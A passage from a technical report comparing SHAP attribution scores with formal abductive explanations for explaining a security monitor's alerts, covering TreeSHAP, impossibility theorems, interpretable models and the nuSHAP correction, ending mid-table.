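*Independent* draws take the unknown features from the background without regard to the values of the fixed ones. *Conditional* draws take them only from cases that match the fixed values. If f is the model's output and v is the case to explain, the two characteristic functions are:

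> Independent: val(S) = the average of f when the features in S are set to their values in v and the others come from random background records

> Conditional: val(S) = the average of f over cases in the background that agree with v on every feature in S

The two agree whenever the features are independent. To see how they can differ, suppose that agents in the background contact an unknown host in exactly the sessions in which they read credentials. This happens in half of all sessions, and the agents work out of hours half the time regardless. The average output is again 1/2, but the scores for the midday alert depend on the method:

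| Feature | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| A, unknown host | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| B, credentials file | 0.292 | 0.25 |
| C, office hours | −0.083 | 0 |

With conditional draws, learning that A=1 also reveals that B=1, so an alert is certain and C can never change the expected output. With independent draws, fixing A leaves B as uncertain as before, so C can still change the expected output in some orders.

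Independent draws show how the monitor responds to its inputs, and they always give a score of zero to any feature it never uses. However, they can feed the monitor combinations of values that no real system produces. Conditional draws show what each value indicates about the output in the environment where the monitor works. They are harder to estimate and can give a nonzero score to a feature the monitor ignores, if that feature is correlated with one it uses.

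*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives an example of this last effect. The model in the example adds two features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. The paper divides up the variance of the model's output instead of a single prediction, but the mechanism is the same. If the correlation is 0.8, the ignored feature gets 16% of the credit, all of which would otherwise go to the first feature.

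Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations and assume that features are independent to simplify computing them. The Shapley axioms do not settle which characteristic function to use, that is, how to value each set of features. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the axioms govern only how to divide the total, and that no rule for dividing it can correct a poorly chosen characteristic function. They consider efficiency the most useful axiom because it ties the scores to the quantity the analyst wanted to explain. The uniqueness theorem holds for each characteristic function separately, which weakens the claim that SHAP is the one correct attribution.

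### Explaining a model from its outputs alone

The general method requires only running the model on chosen inputs. A security team can therefore explain a monitor whose supplier keeps the trees secret, as long as the supplier allows enough queries. An abductive explanation from a solver requires the model itself, translated into logic. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also point out that users can keep the same form of explanation when they replace a model with a better one of another type.

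Computing every term of the formula takes exponential time, so general methods estimate the scores. One approach samples random orders of the features and averages the changes in output. Another, *Kernel SHAP*, runs the model with different sets of features fixed and fits a weighted linear model to the results. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it, prove that the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values under a particular weighting that favours very small and very large sets.

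Estimates vary from run to run, and reducing that variation takes time. Lundberg and colleagues considered a kidney-disease model with 333 features and 10,745 hospital visits to explain. They calculated that general methods would need almost two days of processor time to compute precise scores for all the visits, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of features.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing feature sets

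*TreeSHAP* is a family of algorithms that use the structure of decision trees to compute SHAP scores quickly and without sampling. Lundberg and colleagues developed it partly because an existing shortcut, the Saabas method, gave misleading results. The Saabas method follows a case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output when the tree tests that feature.

Suppose a tree raises an alert only if features A and B are both 1, and it tests A first. If each is independently 1 half the time, the tree's average output is 0.25. When it raises an alert, that average rises to 0.5 after the test of A and to 1 after the test of B. The Saabas method therefore gives A 0.25 and B 0.5, although the two features have the same role and differ only in when the tree tests them. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives each feature 0.375.

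TreeSHAP computes this average for large ensembles. Additivity lets it handle each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, it needs the expected output for every set of fixed features. When the tree tests a fixed feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the case; otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way.

Consider a leaf that records reach when A=1 and B=0, and suppose that 10% of the training records had A=1 and that 90% of those had B=0. For the midday session, where both features are 1, this leaf's weight is:

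- 0.09 if neither feature is fixed, because 10% of records pass the first test and 90% of those pass the second
- 0.9 if only A is fixed
- 0 if B is fixed, because the session then takes the other branch.

Only the features tested on the path to a leaf affect that leaf, so the algorithm can ignore all the others there. It also doesn't have to list every set of the features that remain. The Shapley formula weights a set only by its size, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each possible size as it moves down the tree. At each leaf, it removes one feature at a time from the totals to find how much that feature contributed.

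The XGBoost monitor that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani trained has 478 features, which can form about 10¹⁴⁴ different sets. Calculating Shapley values directly means going through every set. TreeSHAP instead takes a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², for T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. For 100 trees with a maximum depth of ten, that is about ten million. Lundberg and colleagues checked TreeSHAP against the direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

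The speed depends on explaining the sum of the trees' outputs. An alert also depends on whether that sum passes a threshold, and scores for the sum do not convert exactly into scores for the alert. In the boosted version of the three-feature monitor, each tree adds +1 or −1. Against the 50% background, the scores for the sum are +1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for C, so C appears as influential as A and B. The threshold makes the features interact, but these scores leave out that interaction. An analyst should therefore check whether a tool has explained the sum or the alert. Some variants of TreeSHAP can explain a transformed output by working through the background records one at a time.

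### From one alert to many

All SHAP scores for a model share the unit of its output, so analysts can average them, plot them over time or group cases by them. Lundberg and colleagues present this as one of the main benefits of computing exact scores efficiently.

In a model of mortality risk based on 14,407 people, Lundberg and colleagues found medical measurements that had little effect on average but a very large effect for a few individuals. A ranking by average importance would hide these features, but a plot of every person's Shapley scores shows them. Such a ranking could also hide a feature that matters to a monitor only for a rare kind of attack. Lundberg and colleagues also grouped people by their scores, so that each group had a similar risk for similar reasons. A security team could sort a backlog of alerts the same way and investigate similar ones together.

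Another experiment used scores to find faults in a model after deployment. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and the researchers applied the Shapley calculation to its error instead of its prediction. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the score for one of the rooms changed clearly at that point. The scores also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records.

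This is strong evidence that attributions can reveal problems in a data pipeline, but it relies on knowing the correct answer for each case. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, whereas a security team may never learn whether an alert it dismissed was an attack.

### SHAP on alerts in 2025 and 2026

SHAP is already common in security research. Bouke and colleagues cite a systematic review of work from 2020 to 2024, which found that TreeSHAP was the dominant method for explaining tree-ensemble intrusion detectors in industry. They also retrained their own monitors on five different splits of the data. The rank correlations between the resulting feature rankings were between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The explanations were therefore largely reproducible, although a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to an individual alert.

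*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) describes a neural network that flags days on which traders may have manipulated an Indian options market. The network has only three inputs, so the researchers could compute exact SHAP scores by evaluating all eight subsets of those inputs. In the test year, the network flagged all ten days that the regulator had identified, along with 31 others.

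Chen and Hybinette averaged the size of the scores over each group of days. The profiles of the confirmed and unconfirmed alerts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. They regard this as consistent with manipulation that the regulator had not documented, which would mean that some apparent false alarms may be correct. But one would also expect this result if the monitor's mistakes had the same causes as its correct detections.

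*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes how SHAP could support a formal investigation. It argues that a forensic explanation must reflect the model's actual behaviour, give the same result each time and make sense to people without a background in machine learning. Its framework pairs an XGBoost monitor with TreeSHAP and stores each explanation with the model settings, a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the data, so that another examiner can reproduce it.

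In one example, a flow's long duration and high rate of data transfer push the output towards "attack", while the average size of its outgoing packets pushes it slightly the other way. The proposed report describes the flow's pattern as consistent with someone taking data out of the network. The scores support the account of which features moved the output, but the link to data theft comes from the examiner's knowledge of what such thefts look like.

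The framework therefore treats SHAP scores as indicators that support an expert's judgment, not as proof of intent. No one has yet tested it with practising forensic examiners, so there is no evidence on whether they would keep to that distinction in their reports.

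## The case against relying on either

Other researchers doubt that any explanation produced after a verdict should count as evidence for it. Some have proved that attribution scores leave basic questions about a model unanswered. Others argue that whoever supplies an explanation may want to mislead its reader, or that a monitor simple enough to read would need no separate explanation.

### Two monitors with the same score

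Suppose two monitors each read one feature, the number of megabytes a session sent out, and each raises an alert when its output exceeds 0.5. The session to explain sent 50 megabytes.

| Megabytes sent | Share of background sessions | Output of monitor 1 | Output of monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 45 to 55 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Over 55 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both monitors output 0.6 for this session and average 0.2 over the background. Each has only one feature, so SHAP attributes the whole difference to that feature, and the score is +0.4 for both. But if the session had sent 60 megabytes, monitor 1 would still have raised an alert and monitor 2 would not have. A reviewer can't tell from the score whether the alert would still have been raised.

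*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the background average (also called the efficiency property). It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

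The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature moves a limited distance from its present value. A reviewer might ask whether a larger value would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Suppose the reviewer uses some rule to choose between two possible answers from the scores alone. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity its chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then:

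> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule based only on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof builds models like the two monitors. SHAP compares a case with background records, some of which are far from it, so one can fix any behaviour near the case and then adjust the model's output elsewhere until the SHAP score takes any chosen value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the case and have the same score.

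### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its present value and that some background records lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP answers these questions correctly for linear models.

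The theorem as stated doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps. But the two monitors above still have the weakness, and each is a sum of two one-test trees. The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features either, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few separate values.

A worst-case result also doesn't show how well SHAP works on the models people train in practice. To find out, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and measured what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only inputs near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better. The experiments did not include tree ensembles.

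The theorem does not apply to a set of features that has been proved sufficient for an alert. Its proof requires two models that have the same explanation but different answers to the question being asked. If a solver has proved that {A, B} forces an alert in one model, a model in which A and B do not force an alert cannot have the same explanation.

This protection covers only the question of which feature values are sufficient for the alert. Both single-feature monitors have the same abductive explanation, the transfer size of 50 megabytes, and neither it nor the SHAP score helps predict what would happen at 60. An inflated explanation would distinguish the monitors, because it would guarantee an alert for every transfer above 45 megabytes on monitor 1 but only for those between 45 and 55 on monitor 2.

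Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a smooth model with ten features responds to a small change, with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives. The check is simpler for one feature of a tree ensemble, because the output changes only at the trees' thresholds. An analyst can get a complete answer by trying one value from each interval between thresholds.

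### Explainers with opposed interests

A bank that refuses a loan knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this with cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so the bank can choose whichever method, settings, model or comparison data suits it without saying anything false.

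*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) supports the point about choosing a model. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank the same features differently.

A security team has no reason to deceive itself when it explains its own monitor's alerts. But a supplier whose monitor has shut down a customer's server by mistake would prefer an explanation that makes the alert look sensible.

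Bordt and colleagues discuss SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, not abductive ones. Abductive explanations leave the supplier less freedom, since anyone with the model and a solver can check whether the set is sufficient, but the supplier can still choose among correct explanations. For the night alert, a supplier who wants to avoid discussing stolen credentials can present {A, C}, the unknown host and the late hour, and leave out the file. The customer can prevent this by asking for every abductive explanation.

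Checking an explanation requires access to the system, and Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with access should ignore the supplied explanation and test the system directly. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they want the examiner to design and run them. Their argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on an opponent's explanation, but it isn't a reason for a security team to avoid computing its own.

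The supplier's incentives also depend on how long the relationship lasts. Bordt and colleagues note that someone who gives a single explanation has little reason to be honest, whereas someone who repeatedly gives bad explanations would lose the reader's trust. That risk encourages honesty only if the customer eventually learns which alerts were correct.

### A monitor simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models people can read, which provide their own explanations. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

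- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Rudin maintains that complex models often have no significant advantage over simpler ones when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it helped the team find errors in the data.

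Rudin also says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model on every input would be the model itself. This is a good objection to an explanation that tries to imitate the whole model. It doesn't apply to a statement about the model such as "A and B together force an alert", which can be exactly true without reproducing every verdict.

A stronger argument for readable monitors is that people often have information the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A reader of the three-feature monitor can see at once that it doesn't use change tickets, and can cancel A's vote when a ticket accounts for the host.

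However, the evidence that readable models are accurate enough comes from other fields, and tree ensembles still dominate network intrusion detection. An intruder who learns a short list of rules can also try to avoid triggering them. Rudin answers a similar worry about credit scores by arguing that people should be able to game a well-designed system only by genuinely improving. That is roughly true of A and B, since an agent that stops reading credentials and contacting unknown hosts is safer, but not of C, because a theft during office hours does just as much damage.

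### Redundant conditions in readable trees

Researchers in formal explainability object that the paths through readable trees contain unnecessary features. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, say that unnecessary conditions often occur in more than 80% of the paths through a decision tree. That figure is near the top of the range for trees trained on 30 datasets. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports that the share of paths with an unnecessary feature ranged from zero to 86%, with a median of about a third. In those paths, between 17% and 45% of the features were unnecessary on average, depending on the dataset.

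Even the three-feature monitor has this problem when written as one tree that tests A, then B, and tests C only if the first two disagree:

| Path | Verdict | Unnecessary feature |
|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=1 | Alert | None |
| A=1, B=0, C=1 | Alert | B |
| A=1, B=0, C=0 | No alert | A |
| A=0, B=1, C=1 | Alert | A |
| A=0, B=1, C=0 | No alert | B |
| A=0, B=0 | No alert | None |

Four of the six paths contain an unnecessary feature, though few readers would struggle with a tree this small. The problem grows with the number of features. Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that raises an alert when at least one of m signs is present must have a path that tests all m signs and finds only one, even though that one is enough to raise the alert.

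Rudin blames long trees on the usual training methods, which choose one test at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would be enough. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar criticism. Rudin proposes searching instead for the tree that best balances errors against size. This may produce much smaller trees, but it does not remove the redundancy. Izza and colleagues found unnecessary features in 55% to 75% of paths in published examples of such optimised trees.

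*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) accepts that redundancy does not make an explanation incorrect. The conditions on a decision tree's path always guarantee its verdict, so redundant ones only take up the reader's time and attention. Software can also remove them quickly, in a few milliseconds per case on average in the experiments by Izza and colleagues. Redundancy is therefore a reason to add a small program that does this to a readable monitor, rather than replace the monitor with an ensemble of a hundred trees.

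Ordered rules can lead to incorrect explanations. Suppose the first rule is "if the host is an approved scanner, no alert" and the second is "otherwise, if the agent read credentials, alert". Explaining an alert by quoting only the second rule is incorrect, because reading credentials does not trigger an alert when the host is an approved scanner. Unordered rules can contradict one another. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) finds that explanations are easy to compute when rule-based models are free of well-known flaws.

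Some simple ideas are also hard to express as a tree. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary where two features are equal. A monitor looking for sessions that send more bytes than they receive would need a long staircase of thresholds, and a person would learn very little from reading them. Adding the difference between the two byte counts as a feature would reduce the staircase to one test.

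### Explanations as idealisations

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that an explanation can be partly false without failing. Scientists often use deliberate distortions, called *idealisations*. For example, the ideal gas law treats gas particles as though they never interact. At low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly matter, and leaving them out makes that clear.

Other distortions mislead, as in a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The model assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. According to one influential view in the philosophy of science, an idealisation succeeds if it distorts only factors that make no difference to the result.

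Sullivan derives a test for explanations from this view. The test removes the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's decision stays the same. If "remove" means letting those features take any value, an abductive explanation passes by definition, but a list of the five highest SHAP scores may fail. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test, but concludes from other evidence that SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods all risk failing as idealisations, so the defence is only partial.

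One remedy is to use several explanations, each for a different purpose, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. Sullivan warns that someone would then have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and that presenting several at once can confuse readers.

### Corroborating an alert

These objections support using a simpler monitor where it detects attacks well enough, and looking for evidence about alerts that doesn't come from the monitor. Such evidence is needed even when the explanation is perfect, because an explanation can't include anything the monitor didn't receive, such as a change ticket.

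Checking alerts against independent evidence can greatly raise the share that are correct. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor raised 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a separate network log shows a large outgoing transfer for 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones. Among the alerts with such a transfer, about 89 are correct and 100 are false, so the share of correct alerts rises from 1% to 47%.

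This calculation assumes that the log is more than a copy of the monitor's input. If both rely on the agent's own account of its actions, one false entry can make both wrong. For the midday alert, a reviewer could start from {A, B} and check the operating system's record of file access, the network log and the change tickets. Checking more than 10,000 alerts by hand would be impractical, so a security team would have to automate the routine comparisons.

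## Whether Shapley scores point to the wrong inputs

Many reviewers will start checking an alert with the feature that has the highest SHAP score. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that this can lead them to the wrong feature. They count a feature as relevant to a verdict if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of that verdict. They found models in which a relevant feature has an exact SHAP score of zero while an irrelevant one has a score above zero.

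The criticism is of how the scores are defined, so faster software or larger samples would not answer it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) makes the same argument more briefly, and *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version. Marques-Silva has not softened the criticism since. On one slide of a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) calls rigorous explainability with SHAP and similar tools "a myth".

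### A tree with two features

The smallest example is a regression tree, whose leaves hold numbers instead of classes. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use one with two yes/no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The case to explain has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so the output is 1. The output stays at 1 for any value of x₂ as long as x₁ is 1, but it rises to 3/2 if x₁ changes to 0 while x₂ stays at 1. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}, and x₂ is irrelevant.

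The SHAP calculation needs the expected output for each set of fixed features. If all four points are equally likely, these are:

- neither fixed: (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2) / 4 = 3/4
- x₁ fixed: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- x₂ fixed: (1 + 3/2) / 2 = 5/4
- both fixed: 1.

Two features can be added in two orders:

| Order | Change from adding x₁ | Change from adding x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 3/4 = +1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
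| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = +1/2 |
| **Average** | **0** | **+1/4** |

The feature that determines the output has a Shapley score of zero because its two contributions cancel. The irrelevant feature receives all the attribution, which comes only from points where x₁ is 0, but x₁ is not 0 in this case.

Shapley scores can rank inputs wrongly without the coincidence needed to produce a score of exactly zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) derives a general formula for trees of this shape. If the output for x₁ = 1 is some number a and the other leaves stay the same, the formula gives x₁ a score of (a − 1)/2 and x₂ a score of 1/4. The score of x₁ is zero only when a is exactly 1, but x₂ has the larger score for every a between 1/2 and 3/2.

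The ranking also stays wrong when the background changes. If each feature is on only 10% of the time, x₁ gets 0.36 and x₂ gets 0.81. The failures also occur without sudden jumps in the output. Létoffé and colleagues construct a continuous model with a bounded rate of change in which the deciding feature again scores zero.

### Scores for the total and scores for the alert

In the example, any change in the output counts as a change of verdict, even a rise from 1 to 3/2, but a monitor has only two verdicts. Suppose the tree is a monitor that raises an alert when its output is above 1/2. Then x₂ = 1 also guarantees an alert, because it makes the output either 1 or 3/2. So {x₁} and {x₂} are both abductive explanations.

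The SHAP scores for the output are still 0 and 1/4, so one feature gets no credit even though either can force the alert on its own. If the analyst computes them for the alert itself, coded as 1 for an alert and 0 for none, each feature gets 1/8. TreeSHAP normally explains the ensemble's total output, so users of tree ensembles face this problem by default.

Some published counterexamples depend on a similar choice. Létoffé and colleagues describe a three-feature tree with four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. One feature alone decides whether the class is 1, but its Shapley score is 0, while the other two features score 0.083 and −0.5. This happens because the calculation averages the class numbers as if they were quantities. If it instead scored whether the class is 1, the deciding feature would get 1/2 and the other two would get 0.

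Shapley scores can still fail when a monitor gives yes/no verdicts. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example that works as a small monitor. It checks A, then checks B if A is 1 or C if A is 0, and raises an alert if the second feature it checks is 1. When all three features are 1, the abductive explanations are {A, B} and {B, C}. A is relevant because it appears in one of them, but its SHAP score for the alert is zero. Learning that A is 1 makes an alert more likely if only B is known and less likely, by the same amount, if only C is known, so the two effects cancel.

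### How often the scores disagree with relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva measured how often such failures occur by checking all 65,536 functions that turn four yes/no features into a yes/no verdict. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 cases. They ranked features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign.

| Failure | Functions with at least one failure | Share of all cases, at most |
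|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% | 0.55% |

The paper's headline percentages are shares of functions, and a function counts as a failure if even one of its 16 inputs fails. The last column divides the number of failures by the number of cases. This gives an upper limit on the share of cases that fail, since one case can contain several failures. The most striking failure, in which the scores completely reverse the roles of two features, occurs in at most about one case in 200.

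The most common failure is also the mildest. C's score of −1/6 for the midday alert is an example.

Trained models gave the following results for irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones:

| Models | Cases tested | Share with a wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Six decision trees with 6 to 10 yes/no features | 3,200 | 31% overall, from 3.1% to 59.4% |
| A published tree for diagnosing meningitis | 768 | 19.7% |
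| A textbook tree for judging whether a melon is ripe | 486 | 16.9% |
| Five decision diagrams with 6 or 8 features | 866 | 11.5% to 33.3% |

The six trees come from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values* and the other models from the *Refutation*. None of the six trees gave a relevant feature a score of zero, so that failure may be rarer in trained models than in arbitrary functions. However, the meningitis tree, one of the other models, gave a relevant feature a score of zero in two cases.

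These percentages don't show how serious the wrong rankings are. In one meningitis case, the absence of a spotted rash (petechiae) is irrelevant but scores −0.143. In absolute value, that outranks two relevant features, the patient's rural location and the absence of vomiting, which score 0.045 each. Because the missing rash counted against the verdict, much as office hours did at midday, an analyst who listed only positive scores would leave it out. In another case, the patient's location is relevant but scores zero, while the patient's sex is irrelevant but scores 0.0004. That also counts as a failure, although nobody would act on a score that small.

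### From small functions to a large ensemble

When critics ask for evidence from complex models, Huang and Marques-Silva reply that "no sound theory can withstand a single counterexample". That is a good answer to the claim that SHAP scores always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. A large ensemble can compute the same function as a small tree, so adding trees does not prevent the scores from being misleading.

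A security team also needs to know how often its own monitor's scores will mislead, which a counterexample can't show. The exhaustive count weights every function equally, whereas training selects functions that fit the data. The experiments also weight every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that would never occur in practice. None of the models in these counts was an ensemble or had more than ten features.

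Not all of these differences favour SHAP. A monitor with 478 features has 114,003 pairs of features that SHAP could rank in the wrong order, while a four-feature function has six. The 5G alerts that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani studied are more direct evidence about monitors of that size.

The scores people see on a screen also differ from the exact Shapley scores. On the six small trees, Huang and Marques-Silva found that the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores in only 3.5% of cases. This is an estimation error, so it would be a problem even if everyone accepted the definition of Shapley scores.

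### The defence that scores explain a departure from the average

The best defence of SHAP is that its scores are meant to explain why the output differs from its average. In the two-feature tree, the average is 3/4 and the output is 1, so the scores must sum to 1/4. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be learned, learning x₂ raises the expected output by 1/4 and learning x₁ leaves it unchanged. The scores correctly explain the difference from the average, but they don't show which feature, if fixed, would keep the output at 1.

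The scores also satisfy the Shapley axioms. The dummy axiom would give x₂ a score of zero, but it doesn't apply because x₂ adds 1/2 when x₁ is unknown.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that scores and abductive explanations may measure different things. They reply that it would "mystify" them if any meaning of the scores could keep results like these from misleading people. The scores do have a meaning, given by their definition, but it is probably not the one most readers have in mind. Huang and Marques-Silva have a stronger complaint about how the scores have been described. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Most people would take this to mean that x₂, which cannot change the output in this case, must score zero.

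Létoffé and colleagues call a Shapley score misleading when it doesn't match relevance, so their results prove a mismatch between two definitions. The experiments did not test whether people who see the scores make worse decisions.

Other defences of Shapley scores are weaker. Létoffé and colleagues quote He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledged in 2025 that studies had found limitations in SHAP but pointed to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and more than 34,000 citations. Citations show that people use a method, and they would accumulate even if its scores were often misleading. Other researchers recommend that subject experts review the scores. An expert can recognise an implausible sign of an attack, but a plausible feature may still have played no part in forcing the verdict.

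### Reading the scores as a ranking of causes

The defence doesn't help an analyst who sorts the scores and treats the top feature as the cause of the alert. In the two-feature tree, that analyst would investigate x₂, but correcting x₂ would leave the output at 1. Correcting x₁ would change it to 3/2.

The criticism that Shapley scores can point to the wrong inputs holds when SHAP is used to identify the reason for an alert. An impossibility theorem from a separate group, Bilodeau and colleagues, supports a similar warning with a different argument. An analyst can still use the scores to decide where to look first, but needs a separate check before calling a feature the reason for an alert.

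Rerunning the monitor with one feature changed takes little compute, but it misses redundant evidence like that in the night alert. Using a solver to check whether the top few features are sufficient for the alert avoids this problem.

### Scoring sufficiency instead of the average output

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the failures on SHAP's characteristic function and not on Shapley's way of dividing the total. They keep Shapley's formula and propose new characteristic functions. The version that the group has since built into software is simple:

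> val(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the verdict, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature tree, the empty set has the value 0, {x₁} has 1, {x₂} has 0 and the full set has 1. Adding x₁ raises the value from 0 to 1 in both orders, so x₁ scores 1. Adding x₂ never changes the value, so x₂ scores 0.

A feature's *corrected score* is the share of orders of adding features in which it completes a sufficient set. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure a committee member's power, counting the share of orders in which the member's vote turns a losing group into a winning one.

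| Feature | SHAP score at midday | Corrected score at midday | Corrected score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unknown host | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B, credentials file | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C, hours of activity | −1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |

A feature has a corrected score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores don't depend on how common each value is in the background or on how the classes are numbered.

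The correction also removes some information. Corrected scores are never negative, so a reviewer can no longer see that office hours counted against the midday alert. They always add up to 1, so they don't show how far the monitor's total exceeded the threshold. They also can't show that a value was unusual, because they ignore the background.

The features with the highest corrected scores may still not be enough to guarantee the verdict. Suppose the abductive explanations are {P, Q} and {R, S}. Each of the four features scores 1/4, so a reviewer could pick P and R, which together don't guarantee the verdict.

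Corrected scores may also be slower to compute. In 2023, before proposing the correction, Huang and Marques-Silva argued that a score that respects relevance would probably be slow to compute. For one family of logical circuits, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features would be at least as hard, because the score would show whether each feature is relevant. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still describe exact computation of corrected scores as an open research topic. The 2024 paper also outlines a smaller change to the existing SHAP software that removes some of the failures with little effect on speed.

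### nuSHAP and its samples

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates corrected scores. It repeatedly puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time until the set is sufficient. The feature that completes the set gets the credit for that order. The program samples enough orders to guarantee a chosen accuracy, which in the experiments was an error of at most 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5%. If the sufficiency test is exact, an irrelevant feature never gets credit, so sampling error cannot give it a nonzero score.

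Checking every set with a solver would take too long for large models, so nuSHAP checks each set against a sample of records instead. A set passes if every record in the sample that shares the set's values has the same verdict. The check takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

The paper calls the resulting explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate", so nuSHAP loses the guarantee that motivated the correction. Suppose every session without an alert in the sample took place at night and involved neither an unknown host nor a credentials file. Any one feature of the midday alert then distinguishes it from all of those sessions. {A}, {B} and {C} all pass the check, and nuSHAP gives each feature 1/3. C gets as much credit as the credentials file, even though it is irrelevant to the monitor's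 verdict. The paper's claim that nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead" therefore holds only relative to the sample.

This problem is worse for byte counts and durations. If only one flow in the sample has exactly 48,210 bytes, that value appears sufficient by itself. Users can treat nearby values as equal, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one dataset of handwritten digits. They used 50 cases from each table and 20 images, and gave both programs the same samples. They scored how well the programs' top five features agreed from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest-ranked features.

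| Dataset | Type of model | Features | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
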